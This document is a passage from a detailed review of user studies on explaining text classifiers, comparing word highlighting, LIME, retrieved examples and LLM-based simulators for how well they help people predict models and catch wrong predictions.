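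The fourth row shows the best result for highlights in either study. When people saw the prediction with coloured highlights, they followed right predictions 16.4 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 5.3 points in 2019. If they had followed this slightly less accurate model equally often whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would have been about 68%, so they gained about 4 points by choosing when to follow it. Knowing which class each word counted towards may have let them notice when a word counted towards the wrong one. But nobody took the tutorial and then saw the prediction without highlights, so the improvement could equally have come from the tutorial. The two studies also recruited participants separately.

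Adding guidelines and then a statement of accuracy seems to have reduced this advantage. People followed wrong predictions 61.1% of the time with neither and 70.5% with both.

Across the four groups with coloured highlights, 26 of 320 people (8.1%) beat the model on the 20 reviews they each judged, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that people and AI together could outperform AI alone. But with so few reviews each, people who mostly follow the model will sometimes beat it through a few lucky disagreements.

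### LIME's highlights, and a better model that helped less

The third experiment is one of the few in which participants saw highlights from LIME. The researchers trained BERT on the same task, where it reached 90.9%, and explained it in two ways. LIME gave red and green highlights. The other method used BERT's attention values, which describe how heavily the network draws on each word when it builds its representation of the text. Attention values have no sign, so those highlights were all one colour. Participants didn't see predictions. Half the groups first took the tutorial with ten spaced reviews, based on the model and method they would see later.

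| Source of the highlights | Accuracy without tutorial | Accuracy with tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| SVM weights, red and green | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| LIME on BERT, red and green | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| BERT attention, one colour | 54.1% | 58.2% |

BERT was the more accurate classifier, but its highlights helped people less. The differences between the methods were significant, and so was the overall benefit of the tutorial. Lai and colleagues conclude that simple models give more useful explanations.

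There are at least two possible reasons, and the experiment can't separate them. One is that the SVM gives "Chicago" the same weight in every review, so what people learn in the tutorial still applies in the test. LIME fits a new surrogate model to each text, so the same word may be red in one review and green in the next. The other is that ten LIME words may be a worse guide to BERT's prediction than ten SVM weights are to the SVM's own prediction. In either case, results from linear models, including all of the 2019 study, probably overstate how much highlights help with neural networks.

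### Explanations in sentences

Participants in 2020 wanted to know why a word was suspicious. Language models can now give such reasons in plain English. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of this kind with word highlighting, using product reviews instead of hotel reviews.

The researchers first interviewed ten people about what makes a review look fake. The interviewees distrusted long, polished reviews, repeated recommendations and contradictions, and trusted plain language and a mix of praise and criticism. The researchers wrote these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which classified each review and gave reasons. They then used a second prompt to turn the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language" for a shopper.

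The highlights came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a neural network and divides its output score among the words. The highlights and the retrieved examples explained different classifiers, so the study compared two classifiers as well as two kinds of explanation.

In an online survey, 166 people saw both explanations side by side for each of six reviews and rated which was better on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (sentences much better).

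| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | +1.33 |
| Easy to understand | +1.31 |
| Trust | +1.22 |
| Help with deciding | +1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | +1.04 |
| Less mental effort | +0.83 |

The preference is too large to be due to chance. Many participants called the highlights confusing or arbitrary, and some asked for a note beside each one explaining why it mattered. Only a few preferred highlights, usually because they were quicker to read. But the six ratings mostly measured one general preference. Satisfaction and ease of understanding had a correlation of 0.99, and all the others except mental effort also overlapped heavily.

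That preference is partly justified. One reviewer says the product was a Christmas present for a daughter, then later says it was a birthday present for a son. The sentences pointed out this contradiction, which a shopper can check by rereading the review. Highlighting can mark "daughter" and "son" but can't express that the two claims conflict.

Participants rated how much the explanations helped them decide, but the study didn't measure whether their judgement improved. It also couldn't detect overreliance, because ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer might have received equally high ratings, especially since the prompt had asked for convincing explanations.

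Naveed and colleagues didn't test faithfulness either, and they argue that an explanation can help people make sense of a decision without being faithful. Their prompt asked for reasons that match how people think about reviews, whether or not those reasons produced the classification. This is risky for a task where people have poor intuitions. The interviewees treated a lot of detail as suspicious, while the hotel guidelines list concrete detail about rooms and bathrooms as a sign that a review is genuine. The two datasets differ, so both could be right. But if an explanation matches a shopper's mistaken beliefs about fake reviews, the shopper will probably find it persuasive and have no way of noticing the mistake.

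## Movie reviews and edited hotel reviews: can people predict the model?

Readers of the red and green hotel reviews could probably work out the classifier's prediction by counting the words in each colour. Someone who understands a classifier should also be able to predict its output on a text without an explanation. Forward simulation tests this on new texts, and counterfactual simulation tests it on edited ones. In some counterfactual tests, participants predict the effect of an edit they are given instead of making their own.

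An explanation of the test text can reveal the model's prediction. In the two-word classifier, the weights shown for "great but dull" are +0.8 and −1.4, so participants can add them and see that the prediction is negative. LIME's display can also include the surrogate model's estimate of the classifier's output. If participants see such a display for the text they are tested on, the test measures how well they read explanations. To find out whether they have learned something about the classifier that applies to other texts, researchers have to explain some texts and test people on different ones.

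### Guessing the output from highlighted words

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, asked crowdworkers to guess a classifier's output with words highlighted in the test text itself. One small neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative with 83.2% accuracy. Another separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 93.9% accuracy. Each text had 10 or 20 highlighted words, the ones that contributed most to the predicted class as measured by LIME, by deleting one word at a time, or by the gradient. A control condition highlighted random words.

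The sample contained many more wrong predictions than workers would see in normal use, and the instructions warned them that the system could be wrong. Five workers judged each text in each condition, giving 15,300 judgements. The table shows how often workers guessed the model's output correctly.

| Source of the highlights | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 52.2% | 61.6% |
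| LIME, 500 variants | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 variants | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 85.1% | 79.0% |

Real highlights helped people predict the classifier's output. When LIME used 5,000 variants of each review to choose ten words to highlight, workers correctly predicted the output for about 90% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly and 80% of those it had labelled wrongly. The 80% is more impressive because a worker who simply gave each review's real sentiment would have scored close to zero on the wrongly labelled reviews.

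Workers seem to have judged mostly by the marked words. With ten random words highlighted, they were right about only 57% of the reviews the model had labelled correctly and 47% of the others. A worker who ignored the highlights and gave the real sentiment would have been right about nearly all of the first group. Real highlights contain only words that favour the predicted class, so if "funniest" and "hilarious" are marked, the answer is probably "positive". The experiment is good evidence that highlights convey the prediction, but it doesn't test whether people could predict the output for an unmarked text. It also had no condition without highlights, and random ones may be worse than none.

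Nguyen also checked whether automatic deletion tests predict how useful highlights are to people. One measure, which is close to comprehensiveness, was the average fall in the predicted class's probability as the ten highest-ranked words are deleted one by one. The other was the switching point, the share of a text's words that must be deleted, most important first, before the prediction flips. On film reviews, the switching point was 6.6% for LIME with 5,000 variants and 68% for random words.

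Both measures easily separate LIME from random highlighting, but they are much worse at predicting which individual explanations will help. The correlation between the average fall in probability and the share of workers who guessed correctly was between 0.15 and 0.37 on film reviews, depending on the type of prediction, and between −0.16 and 0.34 on newsgroup posts. Nguyen calls these correlations moderate, which overstates their strength. A regression on the film reviews that used the switching point, the classifier's confidence and the type of prediction explained only 18% of the variation in workers' accuracy.

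One email from the atheism newsgroup shows that an explanation can pass the deletion test without helping people predict the model. The classifier confidently assigned the email to Christianity, and the highlights included "thank", "seminary", "question" and "proofs". These words were all more common in the Christianity newsgroup, and deleting a few of them flipped the prediction. But most people wouldn't know in which newsgroup "thank" is more common, and the email was plainly about atheism, so workers guessed "atheism". Nguyen suggests that also showing influential training documents might help in such cases, but didn't test this.

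### Separating the explained texts from the tested ones

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a much stricter test. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with a different explanation method, and the final data contain 2,166 responses from 39 tests. Participants predicted the output of either a film-review classifier that was 80.9% accurate on single sentences or a model that used personal records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year.

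The forward test had four stages:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

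This design measures every participant's baseline without explanations, and nobody sees an explanation of the input they are tested on. Hase and Bansal also balanced the data so that right and wrong predictions were equally common, which meant that someone who always gave the true label would score only 50% on the forward test. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the prediction. Participants had to answer every question, so a method couldn't score well by covering only a few easy cases.

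Practice could account for some of the change between the two rounds of the forward test. By the second round, participants had studied the examples twice and had already answered the same questions once, and no group repeated the test without explanations. Hase and Bansal's claim that any improvement must come from the explanations is therefore too strong.

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME showed five words or other features with their weights. The prototype method showed the typical example that best matched the input and up to six important words, so it was partly example retrieval and partly word highlighting. Anchor gave a rule, such as that the presence of a certain word almost guarantees the prediction. The decision-boundary method changed the input step by step until the prediction flipped. The fifth explanation combined the other four. They didn't test examples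 chosen by influence functions.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Prototypes | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
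| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Combined | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

On film reviews, people's accuracy started at about 63%, and no method improved it significantly. These results are too imprecise to show whether the explanations help. LIME's interval runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the true effect could be a substantial gain, a substantial loss or nothing at all. The interval for prototypes is about as wide, from −6 to +13. Intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so narrowing LIME's to ±2.5 points would take about 15 times the 190 responses it got, which is more than the whole study collected.

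Only two of the 20 results in the table are statistically significant: LIME on income records (p = .014) and prototypes on the counterfactual test (p = .032). With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, chance would produce about one significant result on average even if no explanation had any effect. The prototype result also combines film reviews with income records, so it doesn't show how large the gain was on text alone.

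LIME explains an existing network, whereas the prototype method is itself a different classifier. It compares each review with 40 learned prototypes for each class and chooses the class of the closest one. It was almost exactly as accurate on film reviews (80.6%) as the network LIME explains, but two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Any advantage over LIME might therefore come from the classifier rather than from showing examples. A developer who wanted this kind of explanation would also have to replace the classifier already in use.

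### What a prediction from weights looks like

Two of the counterfactual items show how LIME can help or fail. In one, the model had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and the edited version began "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment". LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a smaller negative weight to "sucks". The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", a fair substitute, so a reader could infer that the output would stay positive, as it did. Five of the six people who saw LIME or prototypes got this right, up from three before they saw the explanations.

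The other sentence was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The edit turned it into "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the prediction flipped to negative. LIME's five words all had weights below 0.04 in size, while the surrogate model's starting value, before counting any words, was 0.91. Three of those five words had changed, but their weights gave no reason to expect that changing them would flip the prediction. After seeing the explanations, people got only 7 of 13 answers right, and no method improved on its earlier score. "Devoid events" is not a natural phrase, and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that their edits often produced such text. They still consider it a fair test because a classifier has to give some output for any input.

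### High ratings, uncertain benefit

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system made its prediction. On film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating (4.78), although its estimated benefit was only one point. Prototypes averaged 4.45 and Anchor 3.86.

In the counterfactual test, participants rated an explanation and then used it to make a prediction, so the researchers could compare ratings with accuracy. If people can recognise useful explanations, they should predict more accurately after seeing the ones they rate highly. On film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, but they note that they haven't ruled out a relationship. Ratings are easy to collect, but this result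 is a good reason not to use them in place of a prediction test.

### Editing hotel reviews to change the output

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants complained that it was hard to study 16 examples and then answer from memory. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues instead let people experiment with the classifier, using the fake hotel reviews described earlier. People can barely spot the fakes, so they can't predict the model's answers well just by giving the true label.

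Participants worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. For each, they first guessed whether the classifier had labeled it genuine or fake. They then saw the prediction and had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence. The prediction and confidence updated as they typed. Highlights appeared only on the training reviews, after the guess, and also updated with each edit.

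Edits had to preserve the review's opinion of the hotel. Participants could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not invent rude staff. The 173 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, spent about 90 minutes on the study and earned $20 plus small bonuses. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so even those without highlights saw the classifier's output on about 225 different texts.

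Participants were split into seven groups of about 25 people. Two groups worked with a logistic regression, a linear model that was 87.8% accurate. One of them saw no highlights, and the other saw words highlighted according to the model's weights. The other five groups worked with a BERT classifier that was 89.8% accurate. Of these, one had no explanations, one saw highlights from LIME, and one saw highlights from integrated gradients.

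The last two groups saw explanations from a linear "student" model trained to imitate BERT. Arora and colleagues ran BERT on about 13,700 further hotel reviews and trained the student on its predictions. The student matched BERT's predictions 88.2% of the time. It is a surrogate model like LIME's, but the same student is used for all reviews, so a word has the same weight wherever it appears. Both groups saw words highlighted according to these weights, and one group also saw global cues, the 20 words with the largest weights for each class.

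| Classifier and training explanation | Outputs guessed correctly | Test reviews flipped | Fall in confidence on test reviews, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, own weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
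| BERT, student's weights and global cues | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, which were only a little better than chance. This held even for the linear model, whose weights describe it exactly. Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than the earlier ones because participants could test any idea on the live classifier. But the result doesn't rule out small benefits. The estimated gain from the student's weights was 3.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to +8.8.

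Editing gave a clearer result. Compared with no explanation, the student's weights and global cues together raised the share of test reviews for which people flipped the model's prediction by an estimated 18.7 percentage points (interval 10.8 to 26.6). The student's weights alone also seemed to help, but the improvement was not significant at the 5% level. LIME's highlights didn't help during training, when people could see them, or in the test. Integrated gradients helped only during training.

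While the linear model's weights were visible, people flipped 36.7% of the training reviews, compared with 8.2% without the weights. This advantage almost vanished on the test reviews, where the model's confidence fell about 3 points more for people who had seen the weights. Arora and colleagues describe this difference as significant at the 5% level in their text, but their results table marks it as significant only at the 10% level, with an interval that includes zero.

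The two-word classifier suggests how people could learn to change BERT's output without being able to predict it. Someone who knows only that "dull" counts against a review can raise the score of "great but dull" from −0.6 to 0.8 by deleting that word. To predict the original output, they would also need to know that "dull" outweighs "great". A hotel review contains many such words, and adding up their weights in one's head is much harder than finding one word to remove.

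LIME failed even though people used its highlights. The first word they replaced was among the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time with LIME, compared with 51% for integrated gradients and 47% for the student's weights. However, editing LIME's words reduced BERT's confidence less. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, a linear model's weights also helped people more than LIME did. One likely reason in both cases is that LIME's score for a word can change from one review to the next.

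The success of the global cues also needs some caution, because that group got a list of 40 words as well as highlights, and so had more information than the LIME group. Nobody saw cues from a linear model trained on the human labels, so some of the benefit may have come from learning what fake reviews in this dataset look like rather than anything specific to BERT.

### Language models in place of participants

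More precise results would take many more participants, so researchers have tried having language models make the predictions instead. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model 20 texts with a classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and asked it to predict the outputs for 20 others. The explanations described concepts inside the classifier instead of highlighting words. As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, the explained and tested texts were separate, and half of the classifier's predictions were wrong. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They say that such simulators can show which human studies are worth paying for, but don't replace those studies.

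A simulator can score well without using the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with four simulators and added LIME's word scores for the learning examples. Given only a task description and the class names, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets. Always giving the true label would score 50%, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because some texts mislead the simulator and the classifier in the same way.

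LIME's scores produced a small but significant gain with one of the four simulators, no significant change with two, and a significant loss with the weakest. On long film reviews, the simulators' answers nearly always matched the true sentiment but matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. The simulators were judging the sentiment of the reviews rather than predicting the classifier's output, and instructing them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

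Replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut, but an explanation can then help just by revealing the names. An "explanation" that only gave the real name of each class beat every genuine method Poché and colleagues tested. They recommend that any such test include a useless explanation like this one, several simulators, and tasks that are hard to solve directly. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step, so larger models might use explanations better.

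Unlike studies that withhold explanations during testing, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model to predict the classifier's output and also gives it word-level explanations of the test texts, on the grounds that these contain no additional information. But the choice of words is itself information, since Nguyen's crowdworkers could identify the output from the highlights.

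An explanation can help a simulator predict a model's answers without giving it information about the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to predict how smaller language models would answer a second question about a passage, given an explanation of their first answer. Naming the most important word changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, while quoting the most important sentence added 10 to 17 points. The models' own step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24 points, but one model's reasoning also helped predict the other models' answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points for predicting Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 for predicting the other models' answers, so much of the benefit came from information about the passage.

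People may not get the same benefit from an explanation as a simulator does. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 people written explanations of GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions of the questions. The explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. For language models doing a similar task, the average gains were about 15 points with a stronger model and 31 with a weaker one. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, since the language models could decline to guess. But even on the questions that people had answered, a language model's guess matched the person's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin flips. With the explanations, people's confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale, far more than a two-percentage-point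 gain in accuracy would justify.

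## Sentiment, toxicity and biographies: can people spot wrong predictions?

The misplaced confidence that Hong and Roth found does more harm when someone has to decide whether to accept a classifier's prediction. Appropriate reliance means accepting the classifier's correct predictions and rejecting its wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one.

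Suppose a two-class model is right about 84 of 100 texts, and three people use it as an adviser:

| Person | Follows right prediction | Rejects right prediction | Follows wrong prediction | Rejects wrong prediction | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 84 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 84 |
| Rejects a quarter at random | 63 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 67 |
| Chooses what to reject | 80 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 90 |

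The last person beats the model because 10 of the 14 predictions they reject are wrong. In any two-class task, a person does better than the model only if more than half of the predictions they reject are wrong. An explanation might correctly raise someone's estimate of the chance that a prediction is wrong from 16% to 40%, but they should still accept the prediction unless they have another reason to doubt it. With more than two classes, rejecting mostly wrong predictions may not be enough, because a person may replace a wrong label with another wrong one.

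### Sentiment: when people are as good as the model

Agreeing with the hotel-review classifier was a good strategy because it was far more accurate than people were. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether people and a classifier of similar accuracy could together beat either one alone, which they call complementary performance. They chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which their classifier, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was right 84% of the time. In a pilot, people without help had classified 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly.

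Participants judged all 50 reviews of one kind and learned after each whether they were right. They earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't do by always agreeing with the model. One group had no help, and another saw the model's prediction and confidence. Three more groups also saw words highlighted by LIME. One saw the words supporting the predicted label, and another saw the words supporting either label. The third saw the words for both labels when the model's confidence was low, and otherwise only those for the predicted label. A final group saw highlights that followed the same rule as the third group's, but one of the researchers had picked the phrases by hand. Each group had about 100 people.

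On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the model's prediction and confidence, which was better than the model alone. Adding highlights for the predicted label gave 88%. On both kinds of review, no type of highlighting significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence. The hand-picked phrases didn't do significantly better than LIME's, so LIME's flaws were probably not the main obstacle to improvement.

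Highlights may have added little because the confidence score already helped participants spot wrong predictions. In each set, seven of the eight wrong predictions were among the 25 reviews on which the model was less confident. A participant who looked only at the confidence score could therefore learn that 28% of the less confident predictions were wrong, compared with 4% of the others.

The averages also combine opposite effects. On beer reviews, highlighting words for the predicted label made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlighting words for both labels weakened this pattern. But on book reviews, highlights for the predicted label raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes on book reviews themselves, and so learned to rely on it less. That is plausible,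 but with only eight wrong predictions in each set, the difference could be due to two or three unusual reviews.

People liked the explanations more than their results justified. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw hand-picked phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its prediction and confidence. For book reviews, the figures were 65% and 49%.

### Toxicity: agreement without improvement

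Most reviews have an obvious sentiment, but people often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, used a task that has a correct answer despite this disagreement. They had 54 people rate each of 96 comments by Wikipedia editors. They then asked 480 others to guess what share of the raters had called each comment toxic, choosing among four bands (0–25%, 25–50% and so on). Each of the 480 judged 48 comments.

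The researchers deliberately chose many comments that the classifier got wrong, so it picked the right band only 37.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for people without help. Following the classifier more often therefore couldn't raise anyone's accuracy, though it had with hotel reviews.

The highlights came from the classifier itself rather than from LIME. One part of the classifier chose the words and a second part made the prediction from those words alone, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's invented film review about Iran. The researchers had trained the first part to leave no toxic words unhighlighted. The classifier often highlighted nothing in comments it classified as harmless.

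| What participants saw | Accuracy | Agreed with the model | False negative rate | False positive rate | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

A false negative here is a toxic comment that a participant judged harmless, and a false positive is a harmless comment judged toxic. None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Seeing the prediction raised participants' agreement with the model by ten points, and it raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. Adding highlights to the prediction changed neither accuracy nor agreement. Carton and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a change in accuracy of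 about five points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

This shows that highlights don't always increase overreliance. One reason may be that the instructions warned participants that the model was "not entirely reliable", which they could probably also see for themselves.

The highlights did change which mistakes people made. When participants saw no prediction, highlights significantly increased the number of toxic comments they missed and reduced their false alarms. People may have concentrated on the marked words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. When participants also saw the prediction, highlights made them agree less with "toxic" predictions and more with "nontoxic" ones. They could question a marked word, but had nothing to question when no words were marked. This could be a serious problem for a moderation team, whose job is to find toxic comments.

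Seeing the prediction slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Adding highlights removed that delay. A much simpler kind of highlighting, which marked words that a linear model scored as toxic regardless of context, did about as well on every measure.

Carton and colleagues suggest that the difficult part for participants was guessing how other people would react to the offensive words, not finding them, and highlighting doesn't help with that guess. *BiasX* (2023) gives this idea some support. In its study of over 450 participants, explanations written in sentences helped people detect subtly toxic posts, a result the paper contrasts with earlier work on highlights.

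### Biographies: highlights against similar texts

Neither of those experiments tested example retrieval. Bansal and colleagues had ruled it out for text because readers would have to make an extra effort to connect a retrieved example with the text in front of them. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared example retrieval directly with LIME highlights.

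Thirteen people read online biographies and guessed whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Another thirteen judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The income task used tabular data, which are rows of named values such as age, education and hours worked. Both tasks used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.

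Each participant first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged them again while thinking aloud, this time with the model's prediction and either LIME (eight cases) or examples (eight cases). For biographies, LIME coloured up to ten words red if they supported the prediction and blue if they opposed it. The examples were the two training biographies most similar to the input by word counts, each shown with its true label and the model's prediction.

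The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on 10 of the 16, or 62.5%. The last two columns below come from adding up their published counts.

| Task | Help | Accuracy overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (text) | None | 60.0% | 68% | 47% |
| Biographies (text) | LIME | 64.4% | 89% | 23% |
| Biographies (text) | Similar examples | 71.2% | 85% | 49% |
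| Income (tabular) | None | 61.1% | 73% | 41% |
| Income (tabular) | LIME | 60.6% | 86% | 18% |
| Income (tabular) | Similar examples | 71.1% | 91% | 38% |

With examples, people gained from the model's right predictions and lost almost nothing when it was wrong. With LIME, when the model was wrong, they lost about half of the right answers they would have given alone. The results for biographies and income are similar, although the tasks and data are very different.

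The study is small, and Chen, Liao and colleagues call its statistics exploratory. Each figure for wrong biography predictions shown with an explanation comes from 39 decisions by 13 people. Nobody saw the prediction without an explanation, so LIME may not have caused the losses. The prediction alone might have misled people just as much, as it did in the toxicity experiment. The comparison between LIME and the examples doesn't have this problem, because people saw the prediction with both. The participants were also unusual, since 42% of them considered themselves experts in machine learning.

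The biography results also depend on what people answered before seeing the prediction. When they were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer in 15 of 20 cases with examples but only 7 of 17 with LIME. When they were wrong at first and the model was right, they switched to the right answer in 14 of 24 cases with examples and 13 of 18 with LIME. Examples seem to have made people harder to persuade in general, which helped overall because it preserved more right answers than it prevented.

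### Why an example might expose a mistake

One common account of overreliance is that any explanation, whatever its content, makes a prediction look reasoned. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people agreed with a claim more readily after someone explained it, even if the explanation was wrong. Random highlighting also made people follow the hotel-review classifier more often.

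The recordings from the biography task suggest that highlights also interfere with reading. Because the highlights are on the text itself, people see which words influenced the model before they form their own opinion. One participant described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue". In the ten cases where someone gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong prediction with highlights, three people were unsure of their own opinion and three agreed with the highlighted words. The other four disagreed with the highlighted words, for example because they found them meaningless, but followed the prediction anyway.

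Retrieved examples sit beside the text, so a person can read the biography first. Unlike highlights, they also show how the model did on similar texts. If it was wrong about both neighbours, it may well be wrong again. In this experiment, the model was never wrong about both neighbours when its prediction was right, in 65 biography decisions and 65 income decisions. When it was wrong about both, people reached the right answer in 9 of 10 biography decisions and 11 of 13 income decisions.

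This warning accounts for much of the examples' advantage. Without the cases where both neighbours were wrong, people given examples were right about only 4 of the remaining 26 wrong income predictions (15%), slightly worse than with LIME. For biographies, they were right about 10 of 29 (34%), still better than LIME's 23%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the recordings suggest another reason. People sometimes learned what to look for from the retrieved biographies. One participant rejected "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did both retrieved examples, which were about professors. Chen, Liao and colleagues think text offers more of these clues than a table does.

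The warning works only if the model makes mistakes on the examples that people see. A large neural network may fit its training data almost perfectly, and then nearly every retrieved example would show a correct prediction. A developer could avoid this by retrieving labelled texts that the model hadn't trained on, but these would no longer explain where the prediction came from. Influence functions might also make the warning less reliable, because they tend to select training texts that the model gets wrong, whatever the input.

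Participants didn't recognise which explanation helped them more. Eleven preferred the feature scores, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Of those who preferred feature scores, seven had been more accurate with examples.

### Contrary results, mostly from tables

Other experiments have found that examples help less than feature scores, or even do harm. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reviews several. Wang and Yin compared nearest neighbours with scores for each feature's contribution, in a task about whether offenders would commit another crime. For people who knew something about the subject, the feature scores met more of the researchers' goals, which included helping people judge when to trust the model. In a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues, people were more likely to follow a confident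 but wrong AI if its explanation used examples than if it used feature scores or rules.

Both experiments used tabular data, so they provide little evidence about word highlighting. A chart of feature scores appears beside the table and leaves it readable, whereas highlighting covers the text itself. Two rows of named values are also probably easier to compare than two biographies. This should have given example-based explanations an advantage, which makes the stock-trading result more surprising.

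In Cau and Spano's own experiment, also with tabular data, 288 people each judged eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI that gave no explanation, or with one of four kinds of explanation. Feature scores didn't make people more accurate than the other kinds of help. Counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change for the prediction to change, raised accuracy, though participants found them harder to understand.

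How researchers choose examples may matter as much as the type of data. In another study by Wang and Yin, examples were no better than feature scores at improving decisions. Chen, Liao and colleagues point out that the study showed only examples the model had classified correctly, always one from the predicted class and one from another, so two wrong neighbours could never appear.

The hotel-review experiment did use text, but it had a similar limitation. Lai and Tan always showed one genuine review and one deceptive one, without saying how the classifier had labelled them. People couldn't tell from such a pair that the classifier struggled with similar reviews, and they followed its wrong predictions more often. The biography result is therefore evidence for showing people the nearest training texts together with the model's mistakes on them, not for example retrieval in general.

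### Checking uncertain predictions

Some organisations ask a person to check a classifier's output only when its confidence is low. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* tested whether highlighted words help people make these checks. The researchers trained a convolutional neural network, which detects short phrases, to label product reviews as positive or negative and to sort scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics.

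The researchers selected predictions with a confidence below 70%, half of which were wrong. Participants saw the predicted class, the probability of each class, and up to three fragments for the prediction and three against it. They didn't see the full text, so the task was harder than a real check would be. They gained 1 point for a confident right answer and 0.5 for a hesitant one, and lost the same amounts for wrong answers.

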